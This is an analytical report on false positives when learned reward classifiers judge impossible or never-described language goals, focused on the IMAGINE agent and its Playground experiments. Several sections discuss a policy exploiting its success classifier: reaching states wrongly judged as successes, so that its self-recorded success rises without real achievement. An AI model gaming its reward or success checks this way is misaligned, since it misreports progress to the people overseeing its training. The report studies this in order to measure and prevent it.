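# False positives when learned goal rewards judge impossible or never-described language goals

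## Agents that judge their own success at goals stated in words

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated room or a web browser. A reward function turns what happened into a number, and training makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. The part of the agent that chooses actions is called its policy. In the simplest setting, there is only one task, and an engineer writes its reward function by hand.

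An agent with many goals needs a policy that takes both the current situation and a goal as input, so that the same network can fetch a cup on one occasion and close a drawer on the next. Each goal also needs its own test of success. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) defines this test as a function that returns 1 if the goal holds in a given situation and 0 if it does not. When the goal is to have an object near some point in space, the test is one line of arithmetic.

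A goal can also be a sentence. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, 2022) gives two reasons why language is well suited to expressing goals. First, sentences are abstract, so an agent whose goal is to reach the garden succeeds whatever the colour of the sky. Second, words can be recombined, so a small vocabulary can express a great many goals.

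The second property matters most for an autotelic agent, a learning agent that generates its own goals and practises them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys these agents. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) uses the same word for agents built on language models, which can write out goals in ordinary language. An imagined goal is a goal sentence that the agent, or a language model generating goals for it, made up and that nobody has used as a description. No engineer has written a test for such a sentence, so the agent has to rely on a reward model, a learned function that takes a goal in words and a situation or trajectory (the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt) and outputs whether the agent achieved the goal. A reward model that outputs only yes or no is called a reward classifier.

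### Where the verdicts come from

One common source of training data is a social partner, either a person or a program standing in for one, who describes what the agent has just achieved but gives no orders or rewards. For example, after a robot has moved about a kitchen for a minute, the partner might say that the red cup is now in the sink. This provides one training example, which pairs the final situation with the partner's sentence and labels the sentence as true.

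The examples labelled "no" come from what the partner leaves out. *Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning* (Lair, Colas and colleagues, 2019) counts a goal as not achieved if the partner has described it before but does not describe it this time. If the partner once mentioned a closed drawer and did not mention it today, today's situation goes into the data as a failure to close the drawer. This works only if the partner mentions everything that happened, because a closed drawer that the partner forgets to mention is also recorded as a failure.

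Reward models trained on other sources of data can suffer from the same kind of mislabelling. The model in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) gets its positive examples from a dataset of instructions paired with finished goals. Its negative examples come from the agent's own experience, but some of them had in fact reached the goal. To reduce this problem, training discards the negative examples that the model scores highest. Such mislabelling teaches a model to reject real successes, so it doesn't explain errors on impossible goals, which have no real successes to reject.

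This data contains no examples, positive or negative, for a sentence the partner has never used. The classifier accepts any string of words, so it still outputs an answer for that sentence by extrapolating from others. Designers often want this, because a network trained on "blue", "plate" and "sink" in separate descriptions may well classify a blue plate in the sink correctly. But the classifier can only output yes or no, so it cannot indicate that a goal is impossible.

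The verdicts are also used in hindsight relabelling, which trains an agent on a past trajectory as if it had been pursuing a different goal, often one it happened to achieve. In an example from *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the agent sets out for a suit of armor but ends up at a blue torch. A teacher supplies the sentence "Go to blue torch", which replaces the original goal, so the failed attempt becomes a successful one for training. *RELACE* (2026) adapts the method to language-model agents with long tasks.

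*GCHR* (2025) points out that relabelled attempts earn positive reward by construction, since the new goal is one that the trajectory really reached. That guarantee depends on how the new goal is chosen. Lair and colleagues use the learned reward function to find goals that an old trajectory might satisfy, so the label is only as good as the reward function. If the reward function wrongly judges that an old trajectory reached a goal, the error can affect training even if the agent never pursues that goal.

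### Four kinds of goal sentence

Suppose the partner in the kitchen has described a few dozen outcomes, and the robot starts to make up sentences from the same words.

"Put the red cup in the sink" is a described goal because the partner has used the sentence and the classifier has examples of both success and failure. "Put the blue cup in the sink" is an undescribed goal. The robot can achieve it, but the reward model never received a description of it, perhaps because the blue cup has always stayed on its shelf.

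An impossible goal has a clear meaning, but the environment's rules or the objects present do not allow it. "Fill the colander with water" is impossible because the water will run out. Teodorescu's example is changing the colour of the sky. A meaningless goal, such as "Put the cup inside outside the cupboard", contradicts itself, so no arrangement of the kitchen would match it.

A success verdict is false whether the goal is meaningless or impossible, so both kinds can be counted together as errors, but they need different remedies. A check on grammar and word order would catch the goal of a cup that is both inside and outside. It would miss the colander goal, which is a well-formed sentence but impossible because water drains through the holes.

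The problem arises because the training data don't distinguish the blue cup from the colander. The partner has described neither goal, but it missed the blue cup by chance and will never describe the colander, because that goal is impossible. The point of inventing goals is to pursue ones the partner hasn't described, so the agent has to trust its reward model on them. By default, it will then trust the model on impossible goals too.

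An ordinary goal that is impossible only in the current scene is a borderline case. The partner may have described "Put the lemon in the bowl" many times, but if there is no lemon in the kitchen today, the goal is impossible for this attempt under the definition above. It becomes possible again once someone buys a lemon. The classifier may have plenty of experience with the sentence, but it still has to judge the scene correctly. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) reports a small test of this sort. The researchers changed the colour in a recorded episode's request so that it asked for a red robot, which made it impossible to fulfil in that scene, and ran the reward model again. The model correctly gave little reward throughout, but the test changed one word in one episode, so it doesn't provide an error rate.

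The achievable share is the fraction of imagined goals that can be achieved. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) call this fraction "precision" in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, the paper on IMAGINE, the first system discussed below. From here on, this report uses "precision" only in its much older sense from the study of classifiers.

### Counting the errors

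Every verdict falls into one of four boxes. The numbers here are for an invented run of 1,000 attempts, of which 50 truly succeeded.

| | Goal achieved | Goal not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: success | 45 true positives (TP) | 95 false positives (FP) |
| Verdict: failure | 5 false negatives (FN) | 855 true negatives (TN) |

A true positive is a verdict of success on a goal that the agent did achieve, and a false positive is a verdict of success on a goal that it did not. Four rates follow from the table:

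- The true positive rate (TPR), also known as recall or sensitivity, is the share of true successes that the reward model calls successes: TP / (TP + FN), here 45 out of 50, or 90%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of true failures that the reward model calls successes: FP / (FP + TN), here 95 out of 950, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of success verdicts that are true: TP / (TP + FP), here 45 out of 140, or about 32%.
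- F1 combines precision and recall in one number: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), here about 47%.

Papers on learned rewards often report only F1. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object in *Balanced Accuracy* that the formula omits true negatives, so a learned reward can have a good F1 and still perform poorly on failures. The choice of goals included in the score matters just as much. Lair and colleagues report an almost perfect F1, averaged over goals that the agent had already discovered, meaning goals that the partner had described. This is the right set for their purpose, since their agent practises no others, but the score would be very weak evidence about imagined goals.

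Most reward classifiers compute a number between 0 and 1 and output yes if it exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate (FPR) and usually lowers the true positive rate (TPR) too. Collot and colleagues recommend the threshold at which TPR minus FPR is largest. They recommend it for language models that grade other models' answers, where the aim is to preserve differences between the models under comparison. That threshold can be a poor choice for an agent that seldom succeeds. If raising the threshold gave the classifier in the table a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1%, the difference between the two rates would fall from 80 points to 69. By Collot and colleagues' rule, the original threshold would be better, even though the higher one would raise precision on the same 1,000 attempts from 32% to about 79%.

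Calibration means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right. When a well-calibrated classifier assigns a 0.8 probability of success, about four in five of those cases are true successes. This match holds for the kind of data used to check it, so a classifier can be well calibrated on described goals and poorly calibrated on goals that were never described. For an impossible goal, the only calibrated probability of success is zero, because no attempt can succeed.

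### When true successes are rare

The table shows a classifier that is right about 90% of successes and 90% of failures, and yet two thirds of its success verdicts are wrong. The reason is that failures outnumber successes nineteen to one, so a small share of the failures is still a large number of cases. In general, if p is the share of attempts that truly succeed,

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

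The numerator is the share of all attempts that are true positives, and the denominator adds the share that are false positives. In medicine this quantity is called positive predictive value, and *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives it from Bayes' theorem, with the prevalence of a disease in place of p. People find it hard to keep p in mind. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a screening test that is positive for about 86% of patients with prostate cancer. This figure does not imply that a positive result almost certainly means cancer, although that conclusion seems natural.

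Automatic judges show the same effect. Collot and colleagues describe one that screened for safety violations in a set where 8.3% of the items were violations. It flagged 76% of the violations and about 15% of the harmless items, so only 32% of the items it flagged were violations.

The table below applies the formula to a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, again with 1,000 attempts. The last column gives the success rate the agent would record if it counted its own success verdicts.

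| True success rate p | True positives | False positives | Precision | Success rate by the agent's own count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | about 32% | 14% |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0% | 10% |

In the first two rows, a better classifier gives more reliable verdicts. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% raises precision in the second row to about 83%. In the last row, the same improvement reduces the number of success verdicts from 100 to 10, but all 10 are still false because the goal is impossible. On an impossible goal, precision and F1 are zero if there is even one false positive, and recall is undefined because there are no successes to divide by. Only the false positive rate can then distinguish a good reward model from a bad one.

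Averaging precision over mixed goals can hide this. Suppose 40% of the practised goals are achievable, the agent succeeds at those half the time, and the classifier has the same two error rates. Of 1,000 attempts spread evenly over the goals, 200 succeed, and the classifier passes 180 of them. It also passes 20 failures at achievable goals and 60 attempts at impossible ones. Precision is 90% on the achievable goals and zero on the impossible ones, which produce three quarters of the false positives, but overall precision is 69%, which sounds tolerable.

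The last column of the table matters for how agents choose what to practise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates success when true success is rare. In the paper's equation, the measured success rate equals the false positive rate when the true rate is zero. An agent that judges success with its own reward model would therefore record a 10% success rate on filling the colander. Many autotelic agents choose goals by learning progress, the change over time in the agent's success rate on a goal. Colas and colleagues recommend this in their survey partly because it should lead agents away from impossible goals, since an agent that never succeeds at a goal makes no progress on it.

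A steady rate of 10% would not harm that scheme, since it does not change either. But the rate need not be steady, because it is a share of the attempts the policy makes, and training pushes the policy towards situations that earn success verdicts. If a colander under a running tap passes as a full vessel more often than a colander on the shelf does, the policy should learn to put colanders under running taps more often, and the recorded success rate should rise. This is an inference from the definitions, and the size of the effect in a given system would have to be measured. In the agent's own records, such a rise would look exactly like learning, and only a check against the true outcomes would show the difference.

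## IMAGINE: the goals the agent invented and what its reward classifier could know about them

IMAGINE's predecessor, LE2 (Language Enhanced Exploration), never had to judge an impossible goal. Lair and colleagues built it in 2019 to control a simulated robot arm that uses two sticks to pick up two objects. A scripted partner can describe 51 outcomes, such as "Grasp the magnetic stick". A description becomes a goal only after the partner has used it, so the arm has already achieved every goal on its list at least once, and the classifier has at least one true success to learn from. Even so, the classifier was much better on some goals than on others. Its precision and recall looked almost perfect on a pooled test set from the start of training, but when averaged over separate scores for each goal, they took around 80,000 episodes, or attempts, to reach that level.

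IMAGINE, which Colas and colleagues published the following year, keeps the scripted partner and the learned classifier, but its agent also invents and practises goals that the partner has never described.

### A world where furniture never grows

The agent lives in Playground, a flat simulated world in which it is a hand that can move, grasp and let go. Each scene holds three objects from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture and two supplies, water and food. Every object is some shade of red, blue or green, and the hand can pick up any of them. The agent is not told which objects can grow or what makes them grow. An animal grows if the hand brings it food or water, a plant grows only with water, and furniture and supplies never grow.

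Goals in Playground start with one of three verbs. The agent can "go" to an area ("go bottom left"), "grasp" an object ("grasp any animal") or "grow" one ("grow blue lion"). Colas and colleagues' grammar produces 256 achievable goals.

The partner is a program, and one of its two jobs is to arrange the scene before an episode to suit the goal the agent has chosen. If the goal mentions a red cat, the partner puts a red cat in the scene, and if the goal begins with "grow", it adds a supply. An ordinary goal therefore never fails for lack of an object, unlike the lemon goal in the kitchen without lemons. When a goal is impossible in Playground, the cause is the rules of the world or the sentence itself.

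A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Colas and colleagues asked how the environment is set up when the imagined goal is impossible. The partner's rules partly answer this. For "grow red lamp", they require a red lamp, because the goal names one, and a supply, because the goal starts with "grow". They specify water or food for an animal and water for a plant, but don't specify which supply to use for furniture such as a lamp. The rules don't help with "grasp red blue thing", because every object has a single colour.

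After the episode, the partner describes the final state. Its descriptions are always true, but they cover only 192 of the 256 achievable goals. In the standard set-up, it gives every one of those 192 descriptions that applies. Colas and colleagues held back the other 64, the undescribed goals, as a test. Most of these are about growing plants. The rest include grasping a fly, grasping "any animal", a few combinations such as "red tree", and everything with the word "flower" in it.

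### Inventing goals by swapping words

The method for making up goals borrows from construction grammar, a theory in which children learn sentence patterns and then fill the slots with other words. The program works only on the text of the goals that the partner has already described:

1. It takes the described goals one at a time and compares each with a list of template sentences, which is empty at first.
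2. If a goal differs from a template in exactly one word, the program records the two differing words as equivalent. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" make "grasp" equivalent to "grow". If either word already belongs to a set of equivalent words, the other joins that set.
3. If a goal has no such near neighbour on the list, it becomes a new template.
4. The program then goes through the templates and replaces one word at a time with each of its equivalents. It keeps every resulting sentence that the partner hasn't already used.

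In Colas and colleagues' example, the agent changes "grasp green tree" to "grow green tree", which is one of the 64 held-back goals. It has set itself a real task that its partner never mentioned.

The same swap turns "grasp red lamp" into "grow red lamp". The procedure cannot separate the two cases because it uses no information about the world. Once two words have filled the same slot in a single pair of sentences, it treats them as interchangeable everywhere. This also explains the contradictions. "Go top" and "go left" differ in one word, so "top" and "left" become equivalent, and "go top right" yields "go left right". "Any" and "red" are interchangeable in front of "lion", so "grasp any blue thing" yields "grasp red blue thing".

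Once invention is switched on, the agent draws half its goals from those described to it and half from those it imagined, according to an early version of the paper.

### The 136 invented sentences

The method produces 136 new sentences from all 192 described goals. Colas and colleagues list every new sentence, so readers can count them by kind.

| Kind of sentence | Number | Example | Status in Playground |
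|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back goals | 56 | "grow green tree" | achievable |
| "Grow" with furniture or a supply | 56 | "grow red lamp" | impossible, since these things never grow |
| "Go" phrases outside the partner's grammar | 12 | "go left top" | counted as unachievable |
| Contradictory sentences | 12 | "go left right" | meaningless |

The 56 achievable sentences cover all the held-back goals except the eight about flowers. The agent cannot invent those, because it has never come across the word "flower".

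Of the 136 goals the agent invented, 56 are achievable. That is 41.2%, the figure in the second version of the paper, while the final version gives 45%. Colas and colleagues do not explain the change, but leaving out the 12 contradictory sentences would produce it, since 56 out of 124 is 45.2%. Of the full list, nearly three in five goals count as unachievable. If the agent picks evenly among its imagined goals, which make up half its practice, about 29% of all its attempts go to these unachievable goals.

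Of the 56 achievable sentences, 45 begin with "grow", as do all 56 impossible ones. Banning new sentences that begin with "grow" would remove every impossible goal on the list but leave only 11 achievable ones.

The official list of goals that cannot be achieved includes 12 oddly worded "go" phrases. Four are reversed corners, such as "go left top", which is on the list because Playground's grammar has an area called "top left" but none called "left top". A person who gave that instruction and then found the hand in the top left corner would probably be satisfied. The other eight combine "center" with a side, as in "go top center", which most people would take to mean the middle of the top edge, and the hand can reach that.

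Whether a success verdict on these phrases is a false positive therefore depends on which definition of success is used. Any such verdict is an error under the grammar, but under ordinary usage the classifier would be right to accept the hand in the top left corner, and the achievable share would rise to 68 out of 136, or half. The lamp case is not ambiguous in this way, because the lamp's size either changes or does not.

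### How the classifier reaches a verdict

The classifier processes the three objects one at a time. For each one, it receives numbers for the object's type, position, colour and size, whether the hand is holding it, the hand's position and the state of the gripper. It also receives the change in each of these numbers since the episode began.

The goal sentence determines which of the numbers count. A small language network reads the sentence and turns it into a list of 100 numbers, and a further layer converts those into an attention vector, which holds one weight between 0 and 1 for every entry in the object's list. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry dims the entries with low weights and leaves those with high weights almost intact. A scoring network, the same one for all objects, then outputs the probability that this object satisfies the goal. In symbols, for object i and goal g,

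pᵢ = f(sᵢ ⊙ α(g)),

where sᵢ is the object's list, α(g) is the attention vector, ⊙ is multiplication entry by entry and f is the scoring network.

The last step is a logical OR, so the whole scene counts as a success if any of the three probabilities exceeds 0.5. This suits goals like "grasp any animal", for which one animal in the hand is enough. It also gives each scene three chances to produce a false positive. If the scoring network wrongly accepted 2% of objects, and its errors on the three objects were independent, it would wrongly accept about 6% of scenes.

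Colas and colleagues examined the attention vectors of one trained classifier. The weights were high on the hand's position for "go" goals and on the change in the object's size for "grow" goals. For words that name an object type, the weights were low on that type and high on the others. When the goal mentioned a dog, for example, only objects of other types sent a signal through.

### Why a mistake on an imagined goal goes uncorrected

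As in LE2, the agent records a failure for every described goal that the partner does not mention after an episode. As a side effect, this corrects many of the classifier's errors on described goals. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts "grasp red cat" whenever the hand is close to a red cat. The policy will learn to hover near red cats. After those episodes the partner will not say that the hand grasped one, and each omission adds a negative example of the kind the classifier gets wrong, which can correct the error at the next update.

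Imagined goals get no such correction. They are not on the list of described goals, so the agent does not record the partner's silence about them. The classifier can wrongly accept "grow red lamp" a thousand times without the agent storing a negative example for that sentence. Its judgment of the sentence can improve only indirectly, through training on other sentences.

Recording the partner's silence as failure for imagined goals as well would do damage here, because the partner never mentions the 64 held-back goals, even when the agent achieves them. An agent that had just grown a green tree would record the episode as a failure to do so, and would soon unlearn its best invented goals. Having the partner say more doesn't solve the problem either. In one variant, Colas and colleagues had the partner give one true description and one explicitly false one per episode, but it still drew both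 from the goals it normally describes, none of which is impossible.

The training mix may also make the classifier somewhat generous. Colas and colleagues build each batch of training data so that one in five examples of every description is a success. Natural data contain far fewer for hard goals: in LE2, failures made up as much as 95% of the examples for some goals. Without a correction of this kind, a classifier could do well by nearly always answering no. But the correction raises its scores. If a goal succeeds 5% of the time and the training data show it succeeding 20% of the time, the classifier's odds of success come out too high by a factor of

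(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.05 / 0.95) = 4.75.

A score of 0.5, the threshold, would then correspond to a true probability of about 17%. The classifier may plausibly overestimate imagined goals too, since the same network scores both, but this is a guess.

As in LE2, the classifier also helps choose goals for hindsight relabelling. For each stored step, the program scans several dozen candidate goals, which can include imagined ones, for any that the classifier marks as achieved. The target is for half of the training steps to be marked as successes. An impossible goal that the classifier often wrongly marks as achieved could therefore enter training often.

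### The scores that Colas and colleagues report

To test the classifier separately from the policy, Colas and colleagues trained it on 50,000 recorded episodes and scored it on states from other episodes. They compared it with a flat version, which receives all three objects as one list and does not score them separately.

| F1, mean ± standard deviation | Described goals | Held-back goals |
|---|---|---|
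| Object by object | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.22 |
| Flat | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

The object-by-object design is clearly better. The flat classifier did so poorly even on described goals that Colas and colleagues judged that it could not be used to train a policy. But the object-by-object design still scores a third lower on new sentences made of mostly familiar words than on sentences it was trained on, and its scores on the new sentences vary a good deal.

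The average of 0.64 may slightly understate the classifier's performance, because it includes the eight flower goals, on which the classifier generalised badly and which the agent can't invent anyway. But even if the classifier had scored zero on all eight, its average over the other 56 would be only 0.73.

F1 also doesn't distinguish false successes from missed ones, though they affect an agent that invents goals very differently. A classifier that never reports a false success but misses 53% of the real ones has an F1 of 0.64, the same as one that catches every real success but is right in only 47% of its success verdicts. In a test set where one state in five is a success, the first would have a false positive rate of zero and the second a rate of 28%. An agent using the first would learn its invented goals slowly, while an agent using the second would often practise the wrong thing. Lair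 and colleagues had plotted precision and recall separately for LE2, and similar plots for IMAGINE would have shown which kind of error its classifier made more often.

All 64 held-back goals are achievable, so the scores in the table measure how well the classifier recognises events that can happen, such as a green tree growing, but not how it judges impossible goals, such as growing a lamp.

### Two sentences worked through

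The classifier's design allows some predictions about particular impossible goals. The predictions below are inferences from that design, because Colas and colleagues did not publish the classifier's outputs for individual sentences.

For the goal "grow red lamp", the scene contains a red lamp, a supply and one other object. The hand carries the supply to the lamp, and nothing happens. If the attention vector for this sentence is like those for other "grow" sentences, it gives the most weight to the change in size, which is zero for the lamp. The classifier was trained on many failures to grow animals in which the size did not change either, so it should classify this attempt as a failure too. Some evidence suggests that it detects growth and not merely the delivery of supplies. After practising imagined goals, the agents came to bring plants water more than food, which would be hard to explain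 if the classifier had rewarded any delivery to a plant.

The third object is a more likely source of false positives. If the program draws it evenly from the 32 types, it is an animal in about 31% of scenes. Suppose it is a red cat, and the hand brushes past it with the water on the way to the lamp, so the cat grows. The classifier then scores the cat against "grow red lamp". The cat is red and has grown, so only its type is wrong. If the scoring network gives the type too little weight, the cat's score exceeds 0.5, the OR passes it on, and the agent receives a reward for growing a lamp.

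How often that happens depends on how well the classifier combines "lamp" with "grow". It learned "lamp" from sentences about grasping, and its "grow" sentences were nearly all about animals, because the partner never described the growing of plants by name. With described goals, the trained agents coped well with distractors of this sort. Colas and colleagues tested them in deliberately confusing scenes, such as one with a red tree, a red cat and a green tree when the goal was to grasp the red tree. The agents succeeded 98.1% of the time, against 97.5% in normal scenes. But the test covered only sentences that the partner had used, and it measured the policy's behavior, which the classifier had influenced only through training.

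With "Go left right", the classifier can go wrong without any rare accident, because the hand is always somewhere. The sentence affects the score only through the attention weights, which can shrink an entry but cannot reverse its sign. The scoring network must therefore distinguish "go left" from "go right" by the pattern of entries that each sentence lets through. A sentence containing both words will produce a pattern that the network was not trained on. That pattern might resemble the one for "go right", so that the right side of the room counts as success, or it might be a blend that leads the network to accept either side or neither.

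If the classifier does accept one of the sides for "go left right", false positives would be far more frequent than with the lamp. The agent can already go right, so it could "succeed" on almost every attempt.

The project page by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) has a video for each of these kinds of goal. In the captions, the researchers write that growing furniture "does not work" and call goals like going left-right meaningless. These judgements don't show what reward the agent gave itself.

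### No published false positive rate

Colas and colleagues report no false positive rate for impossible or meaningless goals. The documentation for the released code, flowersteam's *IMAGINE*, lists a training script, logs of the main metrics and a notebook that shows how each module behaves, but no such rate. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), a later discussion of systems like this one, credits IMAGINE's invented goals with more creative exploration and better generalisation. It also explains that the agent learns its reward function from the partner's descriptions, but its account of IMAGINE doesn't include a false positive rate either.

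Measuring the rate should not be hard. Training with the released code saves copies of the policy and the classifier. Someone could run a saved policy on each of the 56 impossible and 12 meaningless sentences and count the classifier's success verdicts. Every success verdict would be an error, so nobody would have to label the outcomes. The 12 odd "go" phrases would need a separate count, after a decision about how to treat "left top". The policy would also have to pursue each goal during the test, because random scenes could miss those it has learned to produce.

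## IMAGINE: what practice on impossible goals did to learning

A mistake by the reward classifier changes the policy only when it produces a reward. In IMAGINE this happens mostly during replay. The agent stores the steps it takes, and after every two episodes each of six parallel workers trains the policy on about 12,800 stored steps. During training, hindsight relabelling can replace the goal the agent was pursuing at a step with a different one.

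Unachievable goals therefore use up training attempts, and they can also become substitute goals for any step in memory, including steps from episodes in which the agent was pursuing a different goal.

### A search for successes also finds errors

The program checks 40 candidate goals for each stored step. With probability 0.5, it picks one that the classifier marks as achieved, if there is one. Colas and colleagues had a good reason for this design, since most goals are not achieved at most moments, and a policy trained almost entirely on failures has little to learn from. But the search does not distinguish goals that were achieved from goals that the classifier wrongly marks as achieved.

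A worked example gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose the candidates are split evenly between described and imagined goals, as the targets are. Twenty of the 40 are then imagined, and about 12 of those are unachievable, since 80 of the 136 imagined sentences are. Suppose also that the classifier wrongly accepts each of the 12 with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false match is

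1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%.

With an error rate of 5% per check, it is 46%.

A false match is less likely to become a reward when one of the described candidates also holds. If the hand is empty and sits in the top left corner, perhaps three of the 192 described goals hold, such as "go top" and "go left". The chance that at least one of the three is among the 20 described candidates is a little under 30%. In the other 70% of searches, none of the described candidates holds, so the program can't pick one instead of a false match. The table uses 30%, leaves out true matches among the imagined goals, and is based on the assumption that the program picks a true or a false match equally often when it finds both.

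| Error rate per check | False rewards if the program picked one candidate at random | Searches with at least one false match | Share of the chosen "successes" that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% of steps | 11% | about 25% |
| 5% | 1.5% of steps | 46% | about 63% |

So if a classifier is wrong once in a hundred checks, a quarter of the positive examples could be false in situations like this one. With half of the 12,800 steps going through the search, that would be about 600 false rewards per worker in every round of training. The share would be lower when the hand holds something, because many more goals are then true at once, such as "Grasp red lion", "grasp any lion" and "grasp any red thing".

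The 11% figure assumes independent errors, which makes it close to the worst case for a 1% average. "Grow red lamp" and "grow any lamp" probably produce similar attention weights, so the classifier would tend to get both right or both wrong. If all 12 errors always occurred together, only 1% of searches would contain a false match, but each of those would contain 12.

Assuming equal errors may underestimate how often false matches occur. Four of the imagined sentences are contradictory "go" goals, such as "go left right". If the classifier accepted each one whenever the hand was in one particular half of the room, those four sentences alone would produce a false match in about a quarter of searches. The policy would learn nothing very harmful from these matches, since it would only practise going to one side, but they would still replace real successes in the training data.

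### Lamps and plants

In the second version of their paper, Colas and colleagues report that the agent brought food or water to a piece of furniture in 35% of its attempts to grow one. The agent could have behaved this way without receiving any false rewards, so this figure does not show that they caused the behavior.

Plants make a useful comparison because the partner never describes growing them either. Before the agent starts to invent goals, its policy treats plants like animals and brings them food or water equally often. Only water makes plants grow, so about half of these attempts fail. Once the agent practises growing plants, the classifier rewards only the attempts with water, and the policy gradually brings water more often. Colas and colleagues call this "behavioral adaptation". It is the best evidence that a learned reward can correct a policy on goals that nobody has described.

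The correction works because some attempts to grow a tree succeed and others fail. Every attempt to grow a lamp fails. If the classifier judges them all correctly, the policy gets no reward whether it fetches water, fetches food or ignores the lamp, so the reward doesn't favor any of these actions. Its behavior will then depend largely on what it learned from similar sentences, which was to carry a supply to the object named in the goal. The 35% could be what is left of that habit.

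The lack of true rewards also makes the policy more vulnerable to false ones. A few false rewards for "grow green tree" are mixed with many correct rewards for watering trees, but every reward for "grow red lamp" is false. The effect on the policy depends on the classifier's mistake. If the classifier accepts a lamp with water next to it, the policy should learn to deliver more supplies to lamps, and the 35% would go up. If it mistakes the growth of a nearby red cat for the growth of the lamp, the policy should learn to feed the cat, and the 35% would go down even though the agent was being misled more often. Colas and colleagues plotted how deliveries to plants changed over training. The same plot for furniture, alongside the classifier's rewards, would show which of these happened.

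*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) explains that a policy can learn to exploit a success classifier by reaching situations unlike those in the training data, which the classifier wrongly labels as successes. According to the paper, only negative examples that cover every possible situation rule this out completely. IMAGINE's classifier has no negative examples for its imagined sentences, so a policy might exploit it in the same way.

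One of the experiments with the social partner suggests that any exploitation in Playground was limited. Colas and colleagues let the partner speak only during the first 10% of episodes. After that, no new descriptions could correct the classifier, and the policy had the remaining 90% of the run to find its weaknesses. The agents that imagined goals still did significantly better on the held-back goals than agents that had the partner throughout and did not imagine goals. This would be surprising if the policy had learned to fool the classifier on a large scale. But the held-back goals are all achievable, so the policy could have done badly on impossible goals involving lamps without lowering that score.

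### Better and worse goals

Overall, agents that imagined goals succeeded at 76% of the held-back goals by the end of training, compared with 51% for agents that did not. Of the 64 held-back goals, 44 are about growing plants, so much of the gain probably comes from learning to bring them water.

To find out which properties of the imagined goals mattered, Colas and colleagues compared the standard word-swapping method with four alternatives, using ten training runs for each:

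- An oracle imagined only achievable goals. It kept the 56 that word-swapping finds and added the eight about flowers.
- A low-coverage version discarded half of the sentences at random, which left the achievable share unchanged.
- A low-quality version added a string of random words for every imagined sentence that was not a held-back goal.
- A random version replaced every imagined sentence with random words.

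The table shows success on held-back goals. The two middle columns are calculated from the lists of goals, assuming that the agent picks evenly among its imagined goals and that the random strings are all unachievable.

| Method | Achievable share of imagined goals | Share of all attempts spent on achievable imagined goals | Significant gain over no imagination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 50% | yes |
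| Standard | 41% | 21% | yes, on a par with the oracle |
| Low coverage | 41% | 21% | yes |
| Low quality | about 26% | 13% | no |
| Random | near zero | near zero | no |

The first two rows are the most informative about impossible goals. The standard method used 29% of its attempts on unachievable sentences and the oracle used none, yet the two did about equally well. Practising on lamps had no visible effect on the agent's success at growing trees.

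The significant gain disappeared in the low-quality version, but that doesn't prove that the added sentences caused the loss. Colas and colleagues tested significance against agents without imagination, so the low-quality version could have kept a smaller gain that ten runs were too few to detect. Showing that it was worse than the standard method would require comparing the two directly.

The random version served as a control, because training on noise sometimes makes a network generalise better, and this alone might have explained the benefit of imagined goals. Neither random sentences nor random goal vectors, which bypassed language, gave a significant gain. Random sentences also did not significantly reduce success on held-back goals compared with training without imagination. If they produced false rewards, the harm to these goals was too small to detect.

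Colas and colleagues also counted the interesting interactions that agents had, whether or not the agents were trying for them. For interactions that the partner describes, the low-quality and random versions had fewer than agents that imagined no goals, which is the clearest sign of harm in the experiment.

Agents in the low-coverage version practised growing only some of the plants, but they were no better at those than at the rest, and they beat agents without imagination on both groups. Practice on one sentence evidently changes what the policy does for similar ones. The effects of false rewards could presumably spread in the same way, so a false reward for a goal about lamps might change how the agent treats trees, although the standard method's good results suggest this was not a serious problem.

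The low-coverage agents also performed more held-back interactions than the standard ones, which surprised Colas and colleagues. They suggest that with fewer imagined goals, the agents had more time to master each. They recommend choosing goals by learning progress, an idea central to *MAGELLAN* (2025).

### Lost time, false rewards or missing water

Colas and colleagues attribute the drop in described interactions to lost time, since an agent that uses attempts on meaningless sentences has fewer left for useful ones. This must explain part of the drop, because agents without imagination devote every attempt to described goals, while agents with imagination devote only half. The standard method presumably makes up for this because its attempts at imagined goals often lead to something the partner describes, even when the target is a lamp. Attempts to follow random words are less likely to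 do so.

Time explains the success rates less well. Attempts at achievable imagined goals fell from 50% of all attempts with the oracle to 21% with the standard method, with no visible drop in success. At 13%, in the low-quality version, the gain was no longer significant. Both results can be true if the agent needs a certain amount of practice and benefits little from more. But the supplement's conclusion that the ratio of meaningful goals determines generalisation is too strong, because a ratio of 41% did as well as 100%.

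False rewards could also explain this result. If the classifier accepted some of the random strings in many situations, the search for successes would keep selecting those strings, and these false successes would displace real ones from the training data.

One finding suggests that the problem arose in replay. Agents in the low-quality version had significantly more held-back interactions than agents without imagination, so they saw more plants grow, but they did not become significantly better at achieving these goals deliberately. A training set full of false successes could have this effect.

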